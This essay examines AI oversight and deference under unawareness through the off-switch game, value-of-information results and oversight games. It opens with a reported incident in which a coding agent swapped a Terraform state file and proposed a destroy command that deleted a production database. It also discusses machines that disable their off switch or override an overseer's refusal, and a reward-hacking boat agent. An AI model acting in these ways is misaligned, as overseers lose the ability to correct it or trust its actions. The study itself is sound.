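# Deference and Oversight When Neither Humans nor AI Can Anticipate All the Relevant Possibilities

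## Oversight, deference and possibilities nobody has listed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means keeping people in a position to approve, stop or correct what an AI system does. The person or group with that power is the overseer. The system defers when it submits a choice to the overseer and abides by the answer. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, a system unsure of what people want has a reason of its own to defer, because the overseer's decision carries information about what they want. The argument assumes that human and machine already share a list of everything that could matter. Logicians, economists and philosophers call it "unawareness" when something is missing from such a list. Being unaware of a possibility means not having it in mind at all, which is different from thinking it unlikely or being unsure about it.

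An accident on 26 February 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online school DataTalks.Club, was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent was operating Terraform, a program that builds and removes servers, networks and databases from a written description and records what it has built in a "state file". Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He had put the new site into the same Terraform setup as his school's course platform, against Claude Code's recommendation, to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform began building everything again as if none of it existed. Grigorev noticed the long list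 of new resources, asked why it was so long, and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete them. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", on the grounds that it would be cleaner and simpler to remove the duplicates with the tool that had created them. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run the command. He hadn't noticed that the agent had unpacked the old folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. The old file described the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform and its automatic backups, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

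Grigorev never explicitly approved the proposal. He read it, thought it sensible and did not interfere, which has much the same effect as approval when an agent is working under supervision. He was also experienced with Terraform. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he teaches it in his own courses. Fortune (2026) correctly traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but the mistake led to the loss through the agent's proposal and Grigorev's tacit approval. Neither the agent's stated reason for the proposal nor Grigorev's reason for accepting it concerned the course platform.

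Something similar may happen in much larger organisations. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials and bank executives blamed a run of outages at American banks and government bodies in November 2026 on hurried repairs to security flaws, many of which AI tools had found. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the AI may lack information about what else a repair will break, while the person who approves the repair sees a recommendation and not the systems it affects. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it caused any particular outage. According to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), the government described the failures as separate events with different causes. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and a halt to all US flights followed the replacement of old cables. The Grigorev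 case is better evidence because the overseer himself recorded the steps.

### A decision as a table

Decision theory makes the idea of a list of possibilities precise. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson use the example of a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep uprooting the plants by hand. Her problem fits in a small table, with illustrative numbers for the utility of each outcome, meaning how much she values it.

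| | The moth eats the pear | The moth leaves the pear alone |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Pear eradicated (10) | Pear thriving, resources wasted (−2) |
| Uproot by hand | Pear thriving (0) | Pear thriving (0) |

The rows are her options and the columns are states, the ways the world might be that she cannot control. Together, the columns make up her state space. Johanna Thoma writes in an introduction to the subject that such tables have been standard since the statistician Leonard Savage's work of 1954.

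The conservationist gives each state a probability, multiplies each utility by the probability of its state, and adds the results across each option's row. The sum is the option's expected utility. The usual rule, given in the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If she thinks it 40% likely that the moth will eat the pear, releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2.8. Uprooting the pear by hand has an expected utility of 0, so she should release the moth.

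She might first try the moth in a cage. Suppose that a moth that would eat the pear in the wild passes the trial nine times in ten, and one that would not passes twice in ten. She now has four states to consider, since each of the original two can go with a pass or a fail. The trial divides them into two groups, "pass" and "fail", exactly one of which contains the true state. Such a division is called a partition, and its groups are called cells. In the standard theory, learning is finding out which cell contains the true state. She then conditionalises, which means she drops the states outside that cell and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. Her new probability for A after learning E is P(A and E) / P(E). A pass has probability 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48, so after a pass her probability that the moth will eat the pear rises to 0.36 / 0.48, or 75%. After a fail it drops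 to about 8%, and uprooting by hand becomes the better option. Because she can switch to uprooting after a fail, when her original choice would probably have been wrong, the trial raises her expected utility from 2.8 to 3.36. The difference, 0.56, is the value of the information, and the trial is worth doing if running it lowers her utility by less than that.

In the argument for deference, the overseer serves the same purpose as the cage trial. The machine learns which cell it is in from the overseer's yes or no.

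Steele and Stefánsson then point out what the conservationist has left out. The moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants. Her table has no column for this, so the possibility has no probability, not even a low one. The figure of 2.8 is correct arithmetic on an incomplete list. The cage trial cannot repair it either, because conditionalising only moves probability around among states that are already there. The missing column has to come from somewhere else, and its arrival is what the literature calls awareness growth. (In Australia in the 1920s the moth did its job and the cactus disappeared; some other imported controls ended badly.)

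Savage knew that his tables left things out. He called the restricted state spaces people actually use "small worlds" and admitted that he could not formulate criteria for choosing them, as the economist Burkhard Schipper recalls in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (2009).

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

"He didn't know" could describe Grigorev at several points that night, and it would mean something different each time.

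Around midnight he could see from a log that AWS had made a backup at 2 a.m. the previous night, but he could not open the backup. Either it was gone or his console was failing to show it. This is ordinary uncertainty, because he knew both possibilities, and he also knew whom to ask. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, follows the economist Frank Knight in dividing such uncertainty into risk and ambiguity. In both cases a person knows all the relevant possibilities. Under risk she can attach probabilities to them, while under ambiguity she struggles to do so.

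Grigorev also wrote that he had not expected the backups to vanish together with the database. He may have considered the possibility and wrongly given it a probability of zero, or it may never have crossed his mind. Some economists have doubted that these two states of mind really differ, and Schipper's earlier paper answers them with an example about contracts. A buyer is acquiring a firm that may or may not face a costly lawsuit. Under contract 1 the buyer bears the cost of the suit, and under contract 2 the seller does. Contract 3 is like contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller compensation if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first two contracts but avoids the third, under which she is sure to pay. If she is indifferent between all three, a probability of zero cannot explain it, because she would have to assign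 zero to both "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", which is impossible. Instead, the lawsuit clauses play no part in her thinking. The example works only if the buyer misses the clauses in a long document, because reading them attentively would make her aware that a lawsuit is possible.

False certainty and unawareness are corrected in different ways. Conditionalising never raises a probability of zero, so someone who is falsely certain that there is no lawsuit may not change her mind even after seeing a good deal of contrary evidence. But she can say what she believes if anyone asks about the lawsuit, and others can dispute it. The unaware buyer has no belief about the lawsuit for others to dispute, but just mentioning it may be enough to change her decision.

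Private information is information that one party has and another lacks. Economists study it between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. (In economics the agent is usually a person or a firm, while AI developers use the word for software that acts on a user's behalf. Claude Code fits both senses.) *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the two textbook forms: the agent may know what an action costs when the principal does not, or may have taken an action that the principal cannot see. The swapped state file is an example of the second form, since Claude Code had made the swap and Grigorev had missed it. A principal can often get such information by asking. Earlier in the evening, Grigorev had asked why Terraform was creating so many resources, and the agent's answer immediately revealed that the state file was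 missing. He asked nothing before the destroy command because he had no suspicions.

That last gap is unawareness, which Schipper defines as a lack of conception, not of information. Some philosophers use the word only for people who lack the necessary concepts, such as early industrialists, who had no concept of a man-made greenhouse effect. Under Steele and Stefánsson's broader definition, which suits decisions better, a person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Grigorev was unaware by that standard, even though he understood what "terraform destroy" does.

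It is harder to say whether Claude Code was unaware in the same sense. It had earlier recommended keeping the two projects apart, which suggests it had some grasp of the general danger. But the reason it gave for the destroy command concerned only tidiness, though a stated reason is weak evidence of everything that went into a model's output. The wider definition at least makes the question manageable, because we can ask what could enter the decision without settling what it means for a machine to have something in mind.

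Two parties can also be unaware of different things. In another of Schipper's examples, a firm's shares stand at $100. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, but not of an innovation that would raise it by $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. If each were willing to tell the other, both would be aware of both possibilities. An AI system and its overseer have good reason to talk because they can often help each other in this way, but sharing what they have each thought of doesn't help with a possibility that neither has considered.

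People can still know that their lists of possibilities are probably incomplete, which is called awareness of unawareness. They cannot say what is missing, but they can sometimes prepare for it. After the accident, Grigorev set up backups that Terraform does not control. These protect the data against any Terraform command that deletes too much, even if it does so in a way he has not imagined.

### Vetoing an action and stopping it

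The word "oversight" covers two different powers. One is a veto, which means the system proposes an action and cannot take it until the overseer agrees. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) refers to this power when it describes the human's job as setting the task, clarifying it and authorising the actions that need approval. The other is the power to stop an action already under way.

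As users of AI agents gain experience, they seem to move from vetoing actions in advance towards stopping the agent while it works. In Anthropic's study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which covers millions of interactions, newer users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that they step in more when something looks unusual. Experienced users may also be giving the agent different work, so experience may not explain the whole change.

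When neither humans nor AI can list all the possibilities, the power to veto an action and the power to stop it partway have different strengths. Someone deciding whether to veto an action has only a description to go on, and the description may be incomplete. Someone watching the action may notice a problem that nobody described. Grigorev caught the first error this way when he saw that the list of resources on his screen was too long, which he had not needed to predict. But the cancelled command still left duplicates behind, and the attempt to clear them up destroyed the database. He had no useful chance to stop the second command, because it finished before he saw that the course platform was down. Stopping is most useful when harm builds up slowly and visibly, while a veto is most useful when the action is quick or hard to undo, provided that the overseer has some idea of what to look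 for.

Grigorev has since gone back to the veto. The agent may draw up a plan, but he reads it and runs the commands himself. This would probably have saved the live database in February, because a plan for the destroy command would have listed it among the things to delete. He was free to refuse the command then too, so the protection comes from the list as much as from the right to refuse.

### Two questions

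The best-known version of the argument that deference is informative is the off-switch game, a model in which a machine chooses between acting, switching itself off, and proposing an action that a human may stop. The human's answer is valuable in this model because it reflects what the human wants. Grigorev's answer did reflect his wish to get rid of the duplicates. But he had not thought about the database, so his answer carried no information about it, and a machine that took his silence as evidence that the database was safe would have been mistaken. One accident does not refute the argument. An overseer who has not thought of every outcome may still know a great deal that the machine does not, and it is still unclear how much the case for deferring to him weakens when outcomes are missing from the state space.

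If the argument fails, or holds only in part, the right to decide has to be assigned on some other ground. Economists faced a version of this problem well before AI researchers did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that people who draw up contracts cannot foresee or even imagine every circumstance, and that the designers of AI systems are in the same position when they specify a goal. They cite a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game, which learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. For contracts, part of the economists' answer is to settle in advance who holds the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A person can hold that right without having foreseen anything, so the case for giving it to her has to rest on something other than the possibilities she has listed, such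 as what she stands to lose or how the other side will behave once she has it.

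## Why a machine unsure of our preferences would accept being switched off

A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two conditions for a machine to leave the switch alone. The machine should be unsure what the human wants, and her use of the switch should give it information about what she wants.

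Their game concerns a single action. Let U be the action's value to a human overseer, negative if it would harm her. She knows U and the machine does not, but the machine's payoff is always the same as hers. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch or otherwise getting around her. It can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off, for a payoff of zero.

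| The machine's move | She would allow the action | She would switch the machine off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The value of waiting depends on how she answers. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U to her. Waiting then has an expected utility of E[π(U)U], where E means the average over everything the machine thinks U might be. Without asking, the machine can get max{E[U], 0}, because it will act if it expects the action to help her and switch itself off if it doesn't. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

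Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human in this model allows the action exactly when U is zero or more, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The expected value of waiting is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, which gives the main theorem, Δ ≥ 0. If the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is its only best move, even when it is nearly certain that the action is good.

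We can also calculate the size of the incentive, Δ. Let G be the expected gain from the action, counting losses as zero, and let L be the expected loss, counting gains as zero. Acting is worth G − L, waiting is worth G, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, and Δ is the smaller of the two. A machine that already expects to do good gains only L by waiting, so its incentive shrinks as it becomes more confident.

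All of this depends on her answer being related to U. If the switch operated at random, the action would go ahead with a probability p that didn't depend on U, and waiting would be worth p × E[U]. That is never better than the best the machine can do without waiting. The machine also has no incentive to ask if it is certain about U. If it is sure that U is positive, for example, L is zero and it gains nothing by asking. If it also thinks that she might refuse by mistake, it does better to act without her.

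### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a simple example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob is an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything between −40 and 60 to her. Its expected utility is the midpoint, 10, so if Rob could only book or do nothing, it would book.

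Suppose Rob can also ask Alice before booking. There is a 60% chance that she wants the hotel, in which case she says yes and gets 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright. The gain comes entirely from avoiding bad bookings, which would have happened 40% of the time and been worth −20 to her on average.

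Alice tells Rob very little here. Her answer reveals whether U is above or below zero and nothing about its size, and she doesn't have to explain herself. (The example changes if the hotel has a drawback that neither of them has thought of, which a later section takes up.)

### Free information never hurts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to an older theorem about the value of information. According to the theorem, someone who can learn something before choosing, without giving anything up to learn it, never lowers her expected utility by doing so. The cage trial in the conservationist's problem is one instance. The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note and Hosiasson in a 1931 article.

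The proof assumes a finite set of states with a probability for each, a fixed list of options, and a partition of the states into cells. Let V(f) be the expected utility of option f now, and V(f | C) its expected utility after learning that the true state is in cell C. Let f\* be the best option now.

After learning C, she will choose whatever is best given C. That may still be f\*, and if she switches to something else, the new option must be at least as good. So in every cell,

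max V(f | C) ≥ V(f\* | C).

Now multiply both sides by the probability of C and add up over all the cells. The left side becomes the expected utility of learning first and choosing afterwards. The right side becomes V(f\*), because the cells together contain every state exactly once, so averaging the value of f\* over the cells gives back its original value. Hence

Σ p(C) max V(f | C) ≥ V(f\*),

and the right side is the most she can expect if she chooses now. The inequality is strict if there is a cell with positive probability in which some other option does better than f\*.

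The proof uses several premises, and it is worth seeing where:

- The state space stays the same throughout. Every option has a utility in every state before she learns anything, and learning adds no states, options or new utilities.
- She maximises expected utility, both now and after learning. Otherwise she might not take the better option in a cell.
- She is certain that she will conditionalise. The left side values her later choice by V(f | C), which is right only if her beliefs after learning C are the ones that conditionalising gives.
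- The evidence forms a partition. If cells overlapped, some states would count twice and the right side would no longer add up to V(f\*).

Asking for the information must also have no downside. In Russell's example, asking gains 8 units of value, so Rob should stop asking if interrupting Alice does her more than 8 units of harm.

In the off-switch game, the cells are "Alice says yes" and "Alice says no". The state space is also shared in a stronger sense than Good needed, because Alice's answer has to depend on the same U that Rob is uncertain about.

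### Letting someone else choose

Good's theorem is about a person who hears the evidence and then makes her own choice, whereas a machine that defers lets somebody else choose. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a general account of when deferring is sensible. It proposes that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather have it made using her probabilities than your own, and it compares this to giving her power of attorney.

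Philosophers had usually defined deference more strictly, by a principle called Reflection, under which you should adopt an expert's probabilities if you learn them. But Reflection can fail when a good expert is unsure how good she is. Suppose you think two possibilities, A and B, are equally likely. You know the expert will be 90% confident of A if A is true, and 80% confident of B if B is true. If you learned that she was 90% confident of A, you could work out that A was true, so you would be certain of it instead of adopting her 90%. You should still let her decide, since she leans towards the truth either way.

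A popular weaker principle, New Reflection, says that you should adopt the opinions the expert would have if she knew that she was the expert. This is too permissive, because it lets you defer to someone who will be 80% confident of B if A is true and 80% confident of A if B is true, even though she would lose every even bet on which of the two is true.

Dorst and colleagues show that their proposal is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Under this condition, for any quantity X and any number t, if you learned that the expert's estimate of X was at least t, your own estimate should be at least t as well, though it need not equal hers.

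The off-switch game has only one quantity, U, and one threshold, zero. Deferring is a best move for the machine if it expects U to be zero or more after the human says yes, and zero or less after the human says no. If the first condition failed, the machine would do better to switch itself off at the start. If the second failed, it would do better to act. In Russell's example, Rob expects 30 after a yes and −20 after a no, so it would have followed Alice's answer anyway and gives up nothing by promising to.

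The same test works for overseers who are far from perfect. Rob could still do best by leaving the decision to Alice even if she doubts her own judgement. He also doesn't have to trust her about everything. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Similarly, an overseer may deserve deference about what she wants but not about what a piece of code will do.

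### When the overseer makes mistakes

Neth changes the hotel example so that Rob is more confident and Alice less reliable. The booking is now equally likely to be worth anything between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only half a point.

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. She loses an average of 45 when she wrongly turns down a good booking and 5 when she wrongly accepts a bad one. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%. Above that error rate, Rob does better by booking without asking.

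The 1.2% figure is specific to Neth's hotel. In general, when the machine expects the action to be good, deferring stops being worthwhile once the human's error rate passes L / (G + L), where L and G are the possible losses and gains, weighted by their probabilities. For Neth's hotel that is 0.5 / 41, or about 1.2%. For Russell's it is 8 / 26, or about 31%, so Rob should still ask even if Alice gets nearly a third of her answers wrong. Neth's point still holds, since he notes that for any error rate above zero, we can make Rob confident enough to stop asking.

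The kind of mistake also matters. Neth's errors are as common when the hotel would be wonderful for Alice as when she hardly cares. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied a human whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β is zero for a perfectly rational human and grows as her answers become more random. If Alice errs in this way about Neth's hotel, she can give the wrong answer about 8% of the time before Rob does better to book outright, because most of her mistakes cost almost nothing. Which pattern is more realistic depends on the cause. Garbled speech, one of Neth's examples, has no reason to spare the important cases. He also mentions people who lie about their preferences, to others or to themselves, and they may do so most when a lot is at stake.

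For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which measures how strongly her answer responds to what the action is worth to her, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term favors deferring, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty and her responsiveness. The second is the loss the machine would expect if she overruled it at random. The paper's example of the second term being larger is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would give it very little information.

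In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty about our preferences matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Listening without obeying

Neth's example is consistent with Good's theorem, even though Rob satisfies all of its premises and still declines to ask Alice, because deferring to her is different from learning from her. Suppose that Alice errs 2% of the time and says no. The probability that she really wants the hotel drops from 90% to about 16%. But the booking is worth 45 to her on average if she wants it and −5 if she doesn't, so its expected utility is still about 2.8, and Rob would prefer to make it despite her answer.

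If Rob could hear her answer and then do as it liked, it would book even if she said no. That would be worth 40, the same as not asking, so the free information would do no harm, as Good proved. Deferring is worth slightly less, about 39.7, because it commits Rob to obeying a no it would rather ignore. In the terms of Dorst and colleagues, Rob fails the second half of the test because it still expects U to be positive after a no.

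Neth accepts that it is reasonable for Rob to go ahead sometimes if Alice is occasionally wrong and the hotel is very probably good for her, provided Rob's starting probabilities are reasonable. But the reason for making machines uncertain was that nobody knows how to write down human preferences correctly, and writing down correct probabilities over those preferences is presumably just as hard. The theorem holds for almost any starting probabilities when the overseer is perfectly rational, but once she can make mistakes, whether the machine defers depends on getting those probabilities right. I find this the most damaging of Neth's objections, because it brings back the problem that the off-switch game was supposed to avoid.

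Rob loses only about a third of a point out of 40 by deferring in this example, so even a small penalty for going around Alice would restore the incentive to ask. Neth replies that one failure may be enough to cause irreversible harm. He borrows a case from Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and doubts that it will read our wishes correctly, it may go ahead without asking.

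Neth also doubts that machines will always value information, even when they are free to ignore it. A machine whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Machines that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also turn down free information. And a machine may not be certain that it will conditionalise, since doing so exactly is too hard to compute in general. Neth shows that if it has any doubt about this, there is some situation in which it should refuse to learn. This establishes that the guarantee has exceptions, but not that they are common. He also grants that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, which limits what we can learn about them from either the theorem or the objections.

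A machine may also have the wrong model of the person it serves. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that machines should not always obey people who behave irrationally. Neth cites their work and Ryan Carey's 2018 paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, for the point that errors in the model can end deference. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In it, human and machine share a goal that only the human knows.) In the hotel example, suppose that a programming error leads Rob to believe that the booking is worth between 0 and 100 to Alice, when it could be worth as little as −40. L is now zero, so Rob has nothing to gain by asking, and it will take every refusal for a mistake. If it thinks that she errs at all, it will book without her. Alice's refusals cannot correct Rob because it is certain of its false belief.

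### When the machine knows things the overseer does not

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters and the machine knows less. Real overseers often lack information that the machine has, as Grigorev did about the swapped state file. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each side sees only part of the situation. The two still have the same payoffs, the human is rational, and both know every possible state.

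In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the machine knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Older code | Newer code |
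|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

Suppose the machine always asks the human before running code. She doesn't know which code she is approving, so on version 1.0 she averages 3 and −5 and says no, and on version 2.0 she averages −1 and 5 and says yes. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the machine instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, she gives the same answers and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The machine doesn't consult her about older code, even though she is perfectly rational, because running it wastes a little time at worst, while asking would lose the 3 on version 1.0.

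If the machine could tell her which code it had, it could always ask, and they would get (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is among the best policies when the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. They also prove that the machine never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system. If the human sees only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2, then under the best policy the machine always asks her, and the payoff is 1. If she sees the full version number, then under the best policy the machine runs one type of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. The extra information lets her give more useful answers about the other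 type of code, but only if she knows she is being asked about that type.

Limited communication can have the same effect. The table below adapts one of their examples. The machine sees the column and the human sees the row, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Row 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Row 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
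| Row 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the machine cannot send messages, it should always ask. The human says yes only in row 4, and the payoffs add up to 60. If the machine instead acted without asking in case 3, it would get 19 there and 40 from the other two cases, for a total of 59.

Now let the machine attach one of two labels to its request. Two labels cannot distinguish three cases. If it always asks, the best it can do is to give case 1 its own label and let cases 2 and 3 share the other, for a total of 78. But it can also use the labels for cases 1 and 2 and act alone in case 3, where the action does little harm at worst. Knowing exactly which case she faces whenever it asks, she earns 30 in each, and the total is 30 + 30 + 19 = 79. A third label would let it ask every time again, for a total of 83. So the machine always defers with no labels, defers less with two and always defers with three.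 (The payoff of 3 in the third row is slightly higher than in the original example, where the corresponding figure would be 2 and always asking would do just as well as acting alone in case 3.)

This is because a request carries information even without a label. If the human knows that the machine asks only in certain cases, she learns from a request that she is in one of them. When labels are scarce, the machine can make its requests more informative by asking only in some cases. Garber and colleagues leave open how often real situations are like this, but their results show that giving the overseer better information, or the machine a slightly better way to explain itself, does not always make the machine defer more.

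### When asking has a price

In all the games so far, the AI can ask without penalty, but people's attention is limited. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can correct the agent only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the agent can never gain by acting more independently in a way that leaves the human worse off. The conditions are that asking is a burden to the agent, and that a single shared function tracks what either side gains by changing its own behaviour. They treat these as requirements for designers to meet, so the guarantee depends on the payoffs designers choose. They also trained two language models to play the two roles in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access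 to a smart lock, and report fewer safety violations.

Neither player in that game has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives both players some. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is broken and the stack will fall. Its human operator can't see this from the floor, and the robot doesn't know how much she cares about safety compared with speed. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead. She would stop it only if she thought a hazard was at least 34% likely.

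If she treats a request from the robot as routine and learns nothing from it, she will approve the grab. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer from the request that she should stop it. Asking is then worthwhile as long as the robot thinks it at least 12% likely that she is someone who would object, since 100 / 840 is about 0.12. Over repeated rounds, she might also learn from fallen stacks, or the robot might keep asking despite the immediate loss until she starts to take its requests seriously. A single request can work because she already has two possibilities in mind, one of which is a hazardous shelf, and the robot only has to tell her which is true.

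## Formal models of being unaware of a possibility

The operator of the warehouse robot can learn something from its request because a hazardous shelf is already one of the two possibilities she considers. Suppose she had never thought of a shelf giving way. Then, like the buyer who missed the lawsuit clauses, she would not have given that possibility any probability. Giving it zero would mean she was certain that the shelf is sound. *Awareness* (Schipper 2014) surveys models in which an agent must be aware of an event to give it any probability, even zero.

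She doesn't assign the hazard a very small probability either. If she did, she would care about it a little, and a lot if the possible damage were large enough. She has never thought of the hazard, so she ignores it however large the damage would be.

### Knowledge in an ordinary state space

Economists usually model unawareness in terms of knowledge. An event is the set of states in which it is true. Ω is the set of all states, ¬E is the set of states outside E, and K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows that E is true. K(E) is itself an event, so we can ask whether she knows that she knows E.

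In the standard model, where a person learns which cell of a partition she is in, anyone who does not know an event E knows that she doesn't know it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, object to this with an example from the economist Oliver Hart. It doesn't occur to a man having a house built that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wants it, a problem Hart had failed to foresee when planning his own house. The man does not know that the regulations forbid the driveway, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know this.

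We might try to fix the model by dropping that one property, so that people can fail to know that they don't know something. Dekel and his co-authors test this idea with an example about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. If a man breaks in at night, the dog barks. If a strange dog gets in, the cat howls. If nobody comes, both animals are silent. Watson draws the right conclusion from a bark or a howl, but when he hears neither, he still thinks all three states are possible. On a silent night, he therefore seems unaware of the possibility of a human intruder. He doesn't know that there is one, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he still thinks there may be one, in which case he would know it.

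The trouble appears when we apply the test to Watson's unawareness itself. He is unaware of a human intruder on silent nights and only then, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "the night is silent". He never knows that the night is silent, but he always knows that he doesn't know it, so by the same test he is aware of that event. Watson would therefore be aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder, which is impossible unless he has thought of a human intruder.

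### The impossibility theorem

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini prove that the problem is general. Let U(E) be the set of states in which a person is unaware of E. They don't specify how to determine U(E) and assume only that it meets some modest conditions. In the table, ⊆ means "lies within", ∩ means "and", and ∅ is the empty set.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and does not know that she doesn't know it |
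| KU introspection | KU(E) = ∅ | She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) | If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | She always knows tautologies, which are true in every state |

The proof takes one line:

U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose she is unaware of E in some state. By AU introspection, she is then unaware of being unaware of E. By plausibility, it follows that she does not know that she doesn't know she is unaware of E. But by KU introspection she never knows that she is unaware of E, so "she doesn't know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state. By necessitation, she knows whatever is true in every state, so she must know this too, which is a contradiction. There is therefore no state in which she is unaware of E, and since E could be any event, she is aware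 of everything.

Giving up necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if we require only monotonicity, which means that a person who knows something also knows whatever follows from it, then a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. If we require only the even weaker condition that a person who is aware of E knows "E or not E", then a person who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything.

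They trace the result to two assumptions. The first is that every sentence is either true or false in each state. The second is that the only thing that matters about a sentence is the set of states in which it is true. "The shelf will hold or it won't" and "it will rain or it won't" are both true in every state, so they are the same event in the model. Anyone who knows the sentence about rain must then also know the one about the shelf, even if she has never thought about shelves giving way.

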